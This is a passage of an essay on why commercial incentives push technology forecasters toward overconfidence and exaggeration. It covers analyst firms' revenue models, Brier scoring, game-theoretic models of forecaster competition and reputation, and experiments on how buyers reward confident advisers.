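# Commercial Incentives Toward Overconfidence in Technology Forecasting

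## Who sells technology forecasts and how accuracy is measured

Gartner (2021), which sells research on technology markets, forecast that by 2026 game-like features built on non-fungible tokens (NFTs) "will propel an enterprise into the top 10 highest valued companies". An NFT is a unique digital record of ownership, often of a picture or an item in a game. The accounting firm EY (2026) ranked companies by market value in July 2026 and named seven of the top ten: Nvidia, Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft, TSMC, Saudi Aramco and, as a new entrant, SpaceX. These companies make chips, software, phones, oil and rockets, and none of them owes its place to NFTs.

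A technology forecast is a claim about how fast a technology will improve, how many people will use it or how much money it will earn. Companies and governments want forecasts because they sign contracts and hire staff years before they learn whether a technology was worth it. Many kinds of business sell forecasts, and the buyer usually pays long before anyone can check them.

### Who pays, and for what

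Industry analyst firms such as Gartner, IDC and Forrester sell research and forecasts about technology markets, mainly by subscription. According to Gartner's *2025 Annual Report*, the company had revenue of $6.5 billion in 2025. Its Insights segment, which sells subscriptions to its research and experts, brought in $5.073 billion of that, or 78%. Conferences added $645 million and consulting $552 million. Gartner bills its clients upfront, and more than three quarters of Insights contracts run for several years. Its executives call contract value, roughly the yearly worth of current subscriptions, "our most important metric". Forrester, a much smaller company, uses the same measure and reported $292.4 million for 2025, down 6% from the year before.

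Subscribers can decline to renew, so a firm whose advice is useless should eventually lose business, which gives it some commercial incentive to be accurate. But Gartner's annual report attributes retention to clients' "engagement" with its insights and experts, and it describes software that picks research topics by analysing what clients search for and ask about. Gartner also advises both sides of the market, helping companies choose technology and helping technology vendors decide which products to back and how to price them.

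Consultancies, vendors and speakers usually produce forecasts as a side product. A consultancy such as McKinsey earns its money from client projects and gives many forecasts away, and a forecast that an industry is about to change gives firms in that industry a reason to hire a consultant. Vendors earn their money from products, and they publish their own forecasts and reuse other people's. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, put its brand on a newsletter that reprinted Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Predictions for 2015 and Beyond*. In the reprint, Gartner's analysts support their forecast for the number of connected devices by citing a Cisco press release. A paid speaker collects a fee from the event organiser years before a ten-year forecast can be checked.

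News outlets and other publishers want an audience, and a numerical forecast makes an easy story. In February 2022, Gartner forecast that by 2026 a quarter of people would spend at least an hour a day in "the metaverse", a shared virtual world (Gartner, 2022). The press release included no survey or calculation to support the figure. A month later, the World Economic Forum's *We could be spending an hour a day in the metaverse* (2022) attributed the forecast to "a new study".

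Some buyers are skeptical of analysts' forecasts. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, asked several chief information officers, the executives who run a company's computing, how they use the predictions, and none relied on them much. Greg Morley of United Living found them interesting but "aspirational", and preferred advice from peers. He had bought no analyst reports in five years, though he said he would gladly subscribe to an independent review of what the analysts had got right and wrong. A handful of interviews cannot show how most buyers behave, but they suggest that some people who receive forecasts hardly use them to plan. Some may instead use them to support budget requests, a use Morley mentioned.

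In two settings, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, a forecaster's reward does depend directly on being right. Tournament organisers score many people on the same questions, and market traders win or lose money on the outcome.

### Calibration, overconfidence and optimistic bias

Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely occur. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has scored experts' political forecasts since the 1980s, told the business school radio show Knowledge at Wharton that events his experts called 90% likely had happened about 70% of the time.

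That gap is a sign of overconfidence. *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, a 2008 paper by Moore and Healy, distinguishes three kinds. People may overestimate how well they did, wrongly believe that they did better than others, or be too certain that their beliefs are accurate. The third kind, which Moore and Healy call "overprecision", is the one that matters for forecasts, where it means claiming more certainty than one's record or evidence supports. Psychologists test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a particular number, such as the length of the Nile. In the studies Moore and Healy review, the ranges contained the right number less than half the time.

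Optimistic bias is a consistent lean toward predicting larger or faster change. It is easy to confuse with overconfidence because the forecasts that people remember and laugh at tend to have both faults. But a forecaster can also be too sure that little will happen. An analyst who is 95% certain that fewer than ten million people will buy a device is both overconfident and pessimistic if fifty million do.

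Analyst firms' forecasts have been both too high and too low. According to Tech Monitor, IDC predicted in 2011 that Microsoft's Windows Phone would overtake Apple's iOS in market share by 2016, but by the last quarter of that year Windows Phone had less than 1% of the smartphone market. In early 2009, Gartner projected the sharpest decline in PC sales in history, then later that year reported the strongest growth in seven years. Forrester expected advertising spending to go flat in 2018, but in Britain it grew by 6.3%.

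These three cases don't establish that any of the firms is overconfident. A forecaster who gives predictions an 80% chance should be wrong one time in five, so a single miss proves very little, and a few misses that a journalist chose because they were misses prove little more. Showing overconfidence takes many forecasts with probabilities or ranges attached, while showing optimistic bias takes many forecasts whose errors are mostly in the same direction.

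A buyer can correct for overconfidence by widening the range around the forecaster's estimate, but correcting for optimistic bias requires changing the estimate itself. A buyer who treats every confident forecast as hype and marks it down will do worse when the forecaster was too sure that nothing much would happen.

### Hit rate and the Brier score

The simplest measure of accuracy is the hit rate, the share of a forecaster's resolved yes-or-no forecasts that came true. It ignores how sure the forecaster was and how hard the questions were, so anyone can reach a high hit rate by predicting only what everybody already expects.

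The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, takes certainty into account. For each forecast, take the stated probability p, between 0 and 1, and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap between them, then average over all N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × sum of (p − o)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

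A seller says that ten things "will" happen, and two do. If "will" means a probability of 1, each of the eight failures adds (1 − 0)² = 1 to the total and each of the two successes adds nothing, so the score is 8/10 = 0.80. If a forecaster instead gave each of the ten things a 20% chance, each failure would add 0.04 and each success 0.64, so the score would be (0.32 + 1.28)/10 = 0.16. The table shows the scores for other probabilities, each applied to all ten events.

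| Probability given to every event | Cost of eight failures | Cost of two successes | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 8.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 6.48 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 70% | 3.92 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.20 |

Giving all ten events a 0% chance scores 0.20, which is much better than the seller's score but worse than the score for giving each event 20%. The 20% forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which two events will happen. A forecaster who gave 60% to the two that happened and 10% to the rest would score 0.04. Calibration is therefore only part of accuracy, and a calibrated forecaster may still be of little help to a buyer who has to choose between ten technologies.

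The best entry in the table falls at 20% because forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest, at zero, when p = q. A scoring rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

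Other scoring rules that look just as sensible can reward exaggeration. One such rule averages the absolute difference between p and o instead of the squared difference. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 100% lowers the expected score to 0.30, which is better because lower scores are better. A forecaster who optimised for this rule would therefore look overconfident even if their actual beliefs were not.

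### What a seller means by "will"

A fair objection to the 0.80 is that people who write "will" in a press release don't mean 100%, and Gartner's analysts make this point themselves. In *100 Data & Analytics Predictions Through 2026*, a set of slides for a client webinar, the Gartner analyst Duncan (2022) calls the firm's predictions "strategic planning assumptions" (SPAs) and adds, "The point of an SPA is not to be right!" Duncan says the point is to provoke thinking, and tells clients to treat longer-term predictions as less probable than shorter-term ones. In the standard notice on its research, Gartner describes the contents as opinions and disclaims all warranties of accuracy.

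If "will" doesn't mean 100%, the seller's Brier score of 0.80 no longer applies, but there is no score to replace it until the seller states a probability. The score would be 0.65 if "will" means 90%, and 0.41 if it means 70%. Saying that a forecast is less probable than a shorter one doesn't help, because that ranks the two forecasts without giving either a probability. Readers also can't work out how far to trust the forecast.

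Provoking thought is a legitimate thing to sell, but it is hard to reconcile with Gartner's advice in its predictions for 2015, where it told IT leaders to use them as assumptions "on which to base your strategic plans". According to the same document, the firm chose its top ten from more than 160 submissions, on criteria that included "relevance, impact and audience appeal". When Duncan polled the webinar audience on how they used the predictions, one possible answer was as "quotable quotes" to make a business case more credible. A provocation is poor support for a business case, because the person reading the budget request sees "Gartner says" and a percentage, but not the slide about not needing to be right.

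### Forecasts that nobody can score

A resolvable forecast has a date, a measure and a threshold, so that anyone can later say whether it came true. Forrester's forecast that the satellite internet service Starlink would reach 6 million customers in 2025 has all three. Many published forecasts lack at least one, and there are several common ways to fall short:

- There is no date. One prediction in Duncan's slides, about machines automating every type of decision before people take some back, begins "Through forever".
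- The measure is undefined. Gartner (2025) forecast that companies using teams of AI agents for 80% of their customer-facing processes "will dominate" by 2028, without saying what dominating consists of. The metaverse forecast has a date and a threshold, but Gartner's definition covers any device, and it is unclear whether an hour in an online game counts. Nine days after that forecast, Gartner's *Marketing Survey Finds 35% of Consumers Have Never Heard of the Metaverse* (2022) reported that only 6% of 324 consumers felt able to explain the word to somebody else, so asking people how long they spend there would not settle it either.
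- The number comes with "up to". Duncan's list has a forecast that better management of cloud spending will cut budget-planning effort "by up to 40%". A cut of 1% satisfies it.
- The verb is "could", or the noun is "potential". The World Economic Forum's headline turned Gartner's "will" into "could", and nothing that happens in 2026 can contradict it. An estimate of a technology's "potential" value has the same protection.
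- The forecast names a cause that nobody can isolate. Gartner's 2015 list predicted that life expectancy in rich countries would rise by half a year by 2020 because of wireless health monitors. Statisticians can measure the half-year, but not easily the monitors' share of it.

Some forecasts are only partly checkable. In its 2025 list, Gartner also predicts that "death by AI" legal claims will exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026. This bold forecast gives a date and a threshold, but people would have to agree on which claims qualify before they could check it.

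Some technology forecasters avoid vague predictions. The technology publisher SiliconANGLE grades its own forecasts every year, and in *Grading our 2024 enterprise technology predictions* (2024) it says a good prediction should be testable, with a specific number or a clear yes-or-no result. A year later, SiliconANGLE (2025) gave itself a C for predicting that technology spending would grow by 5%, as it by then expected the final figure to be roughly 3% to 4%.

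Forrester also reviews its predictions, while advertising what its *Did our predictions for 2022 come true* (2022) calls "the bold calls our clients expect". Its *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025) lists four hits and two misses. The hits include the Starlink forecast, which came true by June, and the forecast that three out of four companies building ambitious AI-agent systems on their own would fail. Forrester's evidence for the second is an MIT report that 95% of organisations investing in generative AI saw no return, combined with its own guess that agents fare about as badly. The MIT finding is a different claim about a different group of companies. The four hits out of six also don't establish an overall hit rate of 67%, because Forrester chose the six and describes them as "some of" its hits and misses.

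## Why competition for attention pushes forecasters to exaggerate

Forrester advertises bold calls because, it says, clients expect them. But forecasters can have a reason to be bolder than their evidence warrants even when clients are sensible and nobody has a stake in the technology. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) sets out two theories of how career concerns change what forecasters publish. In one, forecasters compete to be the most accurate, which leads them to exaggerate. In the other, they want to seem well informed, which leads them to make safe or vague forecasts. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines the two theories in one model.

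### Public knowledge and private signals

In the model, many forecasters predict a number x, such as next year's growth in sales of some device. They share public knowledge that puts x around μ, with precision ν. Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher precision means less uncertainty. Each forecaster also has a private signal s, perhaps from their own spreadsheet or a talk with a supplier. The signal equals x plus a random error with precision τ. The public uncertainty about x and the error in the signal both follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

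The honest forecast is the best estimate given both sources, which weights each by its precision:

honest forecast = [τ/(τ + ν)] × s + [ν/(τ + ν)] × μ

Suppose the public expects sales to grow by 10%, and one forecaster's private signal points to 20%. If the two are equally precise, the honest forecast is 15%. If the public expectation is four times as precise as the signal, the signal gets a weight of one fifth, and the honest forecast is 12%.

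Forecasters would publish this number if their audience committed in advance to judging them by the size of their errors, but audiences rarely do. Ottaviani and Sørensen suggest that people find it easier to remember which forecaster came closest than how far off each one was.

### Why contestants move away from the crowd

A contest incentive exists when the most accurate forecaster takes most of the attention or money. In the model's contest, everyone publishes at the same moment, and the closest forecasters share a prize. With a very large number of contestants, a forecast f wins only if x turns out to equal f. Its expected value is therefore proportional to:

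(probability density of x = f, given s) ÷ (density of rivals who forecast f when x = f)

If everyone else is honest, a forecaster has the best chance of winning by being honest. But honest forecasts crowd around μ, so a winner close to μ shares the prize with many others. Moving a little further from μ than the honest forecast barely reduces the chance of winning, because a bell curve is flat at its peak, but it reduces the number of rivals right away. A slight exaggeration therefore raises the forecaster's expected prize.

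Everybody can work this out, so the question is where it stops. To keep the algebra short, measure everything as a distance from μ, and suppose that all rivals put weight α on their signals. Let h be the honest forecast. Ignoring constants, the logarithm of the top of the fraction is −(τ + ν)(f − h)²/2. If x = f, rivals' forecasts centre on αf with variance α²/τ, so the logarithm of the bottom is −τ(1 − α)²f²/(2α²). The best forecast maximises the difference between the two, which requires:

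(τ + ν)(f − h) = τ(1 − α)²f/α²

The left side is the cost of moving past the honest forecast, and the right side is the gain from having fewer rivals there. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy, each forecaster uses the same weight as the others, so f = αs. Substituting this and h = τs/(τ + ν) leaves να² + τα − τ = 0, and the positive solution is:

α = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ)/(2ν)

This is always larger than the honest weight. The table shows three cases, with the average squared error from honest forecasting, from the contest and from repeating μ.

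| Signal precision τ | Public precision ν | Honest weight | Contest weight | Error if honest | Error in contest | Error from repeating μ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.500 | 0.528 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.200 | 0.245 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.100 | 0.137 | 0.111 |

The forecaster with a 20% signal would publish 16.2% instead of 15% in the top row, and 13.9% instead of 12% in the middle row. Exaggeration is proportionally greatest among forecasters with little private information. Forecasters in the middle row lose nearly all the accuracy their signal gave them, and those in the bottom row do worse than someone who just repeats the public expectation.

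The amount of exaggeration depends on the ratio of τ to ν, the precision of private information relative to public information. A ten-year technology forecast therefore isn't automatically a bad case, because public knowledge is also poor at that range. A worse case would be twenty analysts who have all read the same press releases and must still sound different.

Because the total prize is fixed, forecasters win as much on average when all of them exaggerate as when none do, but anyone who stays honest alone gives up some winnings. In principle the audience need not lose either, since a reader who knew τ and ν could take the 16.2%, subtract the public 10%, divide by 0.62 and add the 10% back to recover the 20% signal. A real buyer knows neither value, and so can't undo the exaggeration this way.

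### Why a forecaster might play safe

Under the reputation theory, clients try to work out how good each forecaster's private information was, rather than holding a contest. They infer that information from the forecast and compare it with what happened.

Suppose the forecaster with the 20% signal again has equally precise sources, and clients believe forecasts are honest. On seeing a forecast of 15%, clients will infer a signal of 20%. But the forecaster expects growth of 15%, and so expects a 20% signal to look like a mistake. The forecaster would rather have clients infer a signal of 15%, and can achieve this by publishing 12.5%. In general, a forecaster in this position gives the signal the square of its honest weight, so the forecast is closer to the public expectation than an honest forecast would be.

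If clients are rational, this exaggeration can't last, because they will learn to allow for it. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that no equilibrium exists in which forecasters fully reveal their signals. In one equilibrium that does exist, a forecaster conveys only "high" or "low", meaning above or below the public expectation. A client who hears "high" can't tell a signal of 11% from one of 30%. Such a forecast is still less vague than one with no date or measure, because anyone can check later whether the outcome was high.

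Concern for reputation can make forecasters bold as well as cautious. The theory that it makes them cautious assumes they don't know how talented they are. If they do know, they have a reason to be bold. Better-informed people stray further from the public expectation, so a bold forecast can make a forecaster look talented.

### The point where the incentives cancel

Marinovic and colleagues give each forecaster a mixture of both motives. Let θ be the weight on reputation divided by the weight on the contest. The weight on the private signal becomes:

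α(θ) = (√(τ² + 4ντ − 8θν²/(τ + ν)) − τ)/(2ν)

Setting θ to zero gives the contest formula, and raising θ lowers the weight. The weight is honest only when θ = τν/(2(τ + ν)). Forecasters exaggerate when θ is below this value and lean toward the public expectation when it is above. If τ = ν = 1, the honest value of θ is 1/4, or one part reputation to four parts contest. If θ rises to 1 in this example, the weight falls to zero and forecasters go back to speaking vaguely. Career-minded forecasters who place no value on honesty can therefore still be honest, but only if the two opposing pressures happen to balance.

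### What competition leaves unexplained

In the model, forecasters with high signals exaggerate upward and those with low signals exaggerate downward, and on average the forecasts are unbiased. If technology forecasters faced only these incentives, they would exaggerate predictions of failure as often as predictions of success, so optimistic bias must have an additional cause.

Marinovic and colleagues change the reputation payoff to reward forecasts that lean upward. Their main evidence comes from stock analysts, whose employers may win investment-banking business or trading commissions when the analysts are optimistic. They cite Hong and Kubik, who found that more optimistic analysts had more successful careers even after allowing for accuracy. Technology vendors and consultants have a similar interest in optimistic forecasts.

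The model also concerns point forecasts, which are single numbers without probabilities. A forecaster who believes 15% but publishes 16.2% is misreporting, but may still have an accurate sense of how uncertain the figure is. Misreporting is different from overconfidence, but outsiders can't easily tell them apart, because a forecaster who sincerely overrates their private signal would also publish a number too far from the public expectation.

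### What economic forecasters do

Economists have tested these ideas on forecasts of economic growth, where many people predict the same number every year and the actual figure is known soon afterwards. Publicity for these forecasters resembles the prize in the model. *Business Week* used to print a photograph of the previous year's most accurate forecaster with an article naming their firm, and the press had little reason to draw attention to the least accurate.

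Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, argue that this kind of publicity would make forecasters' predictions spread out even if they all had the same information. If fifty people already predict 2.5%, the next one does better to pick a less likely number that few others have taken. The working-paper version tests the idea on 1,197 year-ahead forecasts from 129 firms, which the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* published between 1976 and 1995. The test compares forecasters with different types of employer. An economist at an industrial corporation mostly informs internal planning, whereas an independent forecaster has to attract clients and should value publicity more.

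Laster and colleagues found that independent forecasters' predictions differed from the consensus, the average of the panel's forecasts, by an average of 0.82 percentage points. The average difference was 0.37 points for forecasters at industrial corporations, and banks and securities firms fell in between. The independents also had the largest errors. Of 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period. Four firms beat it in the first ten years and ten in the next nine, but none beat it in both periods.

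The pattern fits the publicity theory, but Laster and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. They had no data on pay, and type of employer explained only 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus. Economists with eccentric views may also be more likely to work independently. The data also show no industry-wide optimism, since type of employer explained less than 1% of whether forecasts were above or below the consensus.

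Laster and colleagues also describe a rival explanation, the "Rolodex hypothesis", named after the rotating card file that journalists used for phone numbers. Some forecasters may become known as permanent optimists or pessimists, and journalists call them whenever they want an extreme view for a story, even if those forecasters are never right. This may suit technology forecasting better than the contest explanation does, because there is no annual award for the most accurate ten-year forecast.

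Marinovic and colleagues estimated their model on *Business Week*'s survey of growth forecasts for 1972 to 2004. Forecasters put a weight of 0.27 on their private signals, about twice the 0.13 that honest forecasting would imply. With the same estimates, the model predicts a weight of 0.32 in a pure contest. The forecasters were too pessimistic on average, predicting growth of 2.7% when actual growth averaged 3.2%.

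The estimate assumes that growth in each year is independent of growth in the others, which is unrealistic, and Marinovic and colleagues say that overconfidence would fit their data as well. Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, try to separate strategy from error with a quarterly survey of about 40 professional forecasters. The forecasters gave too much weight to their private information and too little to public information, such as the previous survey's average, whereas someone who overreacts to news should overreact to all of it. Gemmi and Valchev found neither fault in the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which it releases only after five years.

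The comparison with the Federal Reserve is the stronger part of this evidence. The Federal Reserve's forecasters have no competitors to stand out from, although a forecast that a staff produces together may also avoid one person's overconfidence. The difference in how forecasters weigh private and public information is weaker evidence because overconfidence could also explain it. People who overrate their own sources would also give public information too little weight.

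Two other facts weaken the strategic explanation. First, the survey is anonymous, so forecasters gain no publicity from their answers, though Gemmi and Valchev reply that forecasters reuse the numbers they publish elsewhere. Second, *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* documents that individual forecasters revise their predictions too strongly, including people who don't describe themselves as professionals and presumably have less to gain from standing out. Competition probably adds to a tendency that many people already have.

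Exaggeration can even help someone who reads many forecasts, because exaggerated forecasts reflect more of each person's private information, and private errors mostly cancel in an average. When τ = 1 and ν = 4, the contest raises an individual's squared error from 0.20 to 0.245 but lowers the squared error of a large group's average from 0.16 to 0.09. Gemmi and Valchev estimate that the incentive to stand out makes the survey average 30% to 100% more precise than the average of the forecasters' real beliefs. A buyer who subscribes to a single analyst gets an exaggerated forecast but not the benefit of averaging.

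Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error that the forecasters share. Halperin and Mazlish studied average survey forecasts from 89 countries and found that, at every horizon, unusually high forecasts were too high and unusually low ones were too low. In the contest model with independent errors, the average forecast is too cautious, so contest incentives can't explain this finding unless forecasters' errors are also correlated.

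### Forecasters who called the extreme event

The contest model treats all forecasters as equally skilled, but in practice some are worse than others, and rewarding the winner may favor the worse ones. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a single clue predict them often and are sometimes right.

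Suppose that 90 careful forecasters each have a 2% chance of predicting a particular boom, and that ten reckless ones each predict a boom one year in four regardless of the evidence. If the boom arrives, an average of 1.8 careful forecasters and 2.5 reckless ones will have predicted it, so most of the people who appear to have foreseen it were guessing.

Denrell and Fang tested the argument with two laboratory experiments and three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey. In *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, a *Harvard Business Review* interview, Denrell (2013) reported that the forecaster who correctly predicted the most extreme events (six) had the worst overall record. That forecaster's predictions missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Sung Won Sohn had the most accurate forecast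 in the final period, having correctly expected high inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

According to a critical post on the trading blog Daily Speculations, Denrell and Fang counted a forecast or an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average prediction. They then measured how often each forecaster had made an extreme forecast when the outcome was also extreme. This share had a correlation of 0.53 with the forecaster's average error. The post's criticisms are that people who often stray far from the average will naturally have larger errors, and that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005.

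That link between straying from the consensus and error is largely Denrell and Fang's own point, since picking out the people who called a surprise also picks out people who stray. The short period is a more serious problem, because three years of two closely watched economic series contain few real surprises. The figure of 41.5% also describes only one person.

Denrell says the researchers chose these data because the forecasters "had no incentive to make optimistic predictions", and he thinks temperament helps explain wild forecasts. But Ottaviani and Sørensen use the same newspaper's survey as an example of a contest, because the most accurate forecaster usually gets a write-up. We can't tell from the survey whether its bold forecasters were reckless or were trying to win that publicity. In the model of Laster and colleagues, occasional users of forecasts follow the latest winner. Clients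 who did the same would reward both kinds of forecaster.

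## What buyers of advice reward in experiments

Clients of real forecasters seldom record why they chose one over another, so psychologists have set up small markets for advice in which they control what buyers can see.

### A market for guesses about weight

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had some volunteers sell advice to others. *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* (2009), a *New Scientist* report on Moore's early results reprinted by Crossing Wall Street, describes the setup. Volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser had picked.

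More confident advisers attracted more buyers from the start, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers as the rounds went on. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger.

Advisers made their sales before anyone knew the weight of the person in the photograph, whereas the contest model awards its prize afterward. An adviser therefore gained from sounding sure even if the estimate was wrong.

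In a second study, each guesser had a single adviser and decided only whether to buy. The advisers were still overconfident, and this still helped them sell, but their overconfidence no longer grew from round to round. Competition therefore made overconfidence worse but wasn't its only cause. In a third study, Radzevick and Moore made some advisers more knowledgeable than others, which might have given buyers a basis other than confidence for choosing. Competition still drove overconfidence, and they concluded that customers were "getting what they paid for".

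### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating an adviser's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) tested it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* by asking college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and they thought that adviser knew more. According to Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked on the research, the advisers judged 24 stocks, and two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one.

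The students' choice is partly reasonable. On yes-or-no questions, people may like extreme probabilities because they separate the options clearly. An adviser who gives one stock a 90% chance and another 10% makes it clear which to buy, but chances of 55% and 45% give the client little guidance.

Trusting confident advisers can also be sensible. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) describe a heuristic in which people are confident when they know they are right, and their confidence persuades others. Moore similarly told *New Scientist* that people give narrower ranges on subjects they know well. This reasoning works when adviser and client want the same thing, but fails when the adviser gains from a sale regardless of the outcome, because anyone can then imitate the confidence of someone who knows the subject.

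A large replication supports the heuristic, though the effect is small. Karmarkar and Tormala reported in 2010 that experts are more persuasive when they sound uncertain. FORRT, a project that catalogues replications, lists a 2024 study by Løhre and colleagues as a failed replication of this finding. Their 1,018 participants read a restaurant recommendation from an expert or a non-expert who sounded either certain or uncertain. Sounding certain made the expert more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations and the non-expert by 0.10, though the gain for the non-expert could have been chance.

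### What happens when buyers can check

Overconfidence should be risky for advisers whose clients discover their errors. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested when it is. The 184 participants, mostly students, estimated people's weights from ten head-and-shoulders photographs. They assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound ranges, received advice, and could then revise their estimates. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning a $100 prize.

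Each participant had one fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. Confident advisers stated an average confidence of 95%, and unconfident ones 30%. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time, and participants learned the true weight after each one. Participants later rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale. The table also includes a second study, in which some participants again received free feedback.

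| Adviser | Credibility, first study | Credibility, second study with free feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Accurate and unconfident | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Inaccurate and unconfident | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Inaccurate and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

When feedback was free, the confident adviser who was wrong got the lowest rating in both studies. Confidence raised an accurate adviser's rating in the first study, but the small increase in the second could have been due to chance.

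Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved toward the advice. They divided the change in a participant's estimate by the distance between the first estimate and the advice, so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. With free feedback, the measure was above 0.8 for accurate advisers and a little over 0.5 for inaccurate ones, and the advisers' confidence made no reliable difference.

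The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, also included participants who got no feedback and others who could buy it. Those without feedback couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. They rated confident advisers higher (3.54 against 3.20) and moved further toward their advice (0.93 against 0.60).

Feedback on one photograph cost one lottery ticket, and a perfect estimate earned two. Participants bought feedback only 22% of the time, and 56% never bought it. They were also less likely to check confident advisers, who needed checking more. Only 35% of participants with a confident adviser paid for feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. Confident advisers were again more persuasive (0.77 against 0.54). That advantage came from participants who never bought feedback, among whom the scores were 0.83 and 0.42. Among those who bought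 it, confident and unconfident advisers were equally persuasive. Because participants chose whether to buy feedback, those who bought it may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

Overconfidence reduced advisers' credibility when accurate feedback was free and immediate. When feedback was missing, confidence raised both credibility and influence. When feedback had a price, people followed confident advisers more but did not rate them as more credible.

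The free feedback was also unusually clear. An adviser whose 95% confidence was justified would be wrong five times in a row about once in three million attempts, compared with about one in six for an adviser whose confidence was 30%. Few real advisers reveal their overconfidence this quickly.

### A confident manner and a false claim of certainty

An adviser can sound unsure of themselves, or can say firmly that the outcome is uncertain. Earlier experiments often mixed the two, but *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated them in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020), participants in some of the studies predicted the results of that day's sports games, using advice based on betting-market data. Some advisers began with "I am not sure, but I think",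 and others simply named the winner. To vary the certainty of the advice itself, the researchers had some advisers give a 57% chance, call one team "more likely" to win, or give a range for the total points.

Participants rated the hesitant advisers lower, as the confidence heuristic implies. But they rated advisers who gave probabilities or ranges at least as highly as those who claimed certainty. They did dislike the word "probably" when the adviser otherwise sounded confident. When choosing between two advisers, most participants picked the one whose advice included uncertainty. This preference was stronger when the stated probability was higher, so honest advice may be harder to sell when the probability is 55% than when it is 85%.

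People can like an adviser without following the advice, so the same researchers ran 12 follow-up studies with 17,615 people, reported in Gaertig and Simmons (2023), *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*. Participants first made their own forecast and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Half saw a best guess with a range, such as a 75% chance that two American football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total, with a best guess of 45. The other half saw only the best guess. In most of the studies, participants then chose which forecast to submit for a bonus. The maximum bonus in the ten sports studies ranged from $0.90 to $3.50.

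In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more likely to follow the advice when it came with a range, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The result held for forecasts of sports, COVID-19 deaths and other people's preferences. It didn't depend on whether the advice was good, or on whether participants saw the adviser's past performance.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest two reasons for this. People who know that the world is uncertain may distrust someone who claims to know exactly what will happen. People can also check their own guess against a range. Someone who predicted 70 points, for example, can see that this is unlikely according to the model.

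Some buyers even count high confidence against an adviser. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) sorted people by their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while high scorers tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert. This reversal disappeared when the situation suggested that a forecaster could reasonably be sure. The research covered financial advice, product performance and sports.

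### Whether advisers exaggerate knowingly

If many buyers accept uncertainty, advisers who leave it out may be misjudging their customers, or may sincerely believe what they say. In *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, Van Zant (2021) compared what people told clients with what they reported in private.

In the first of five studies, 216 online workers predicted whether each of ten stocks would end above or below a given price, and stated their confidence. Some did this privately, while others acted as advisers and earned a ticket for a $50 raffle each time a partner paid to see their prediction. The partner was really an algorithm, based on the choices of 101 earlier participants and designed to punish overconfidence. After a wrong prediction, each extra percentage point of confidence cut an adviser's odds of being hired next time by 5%.

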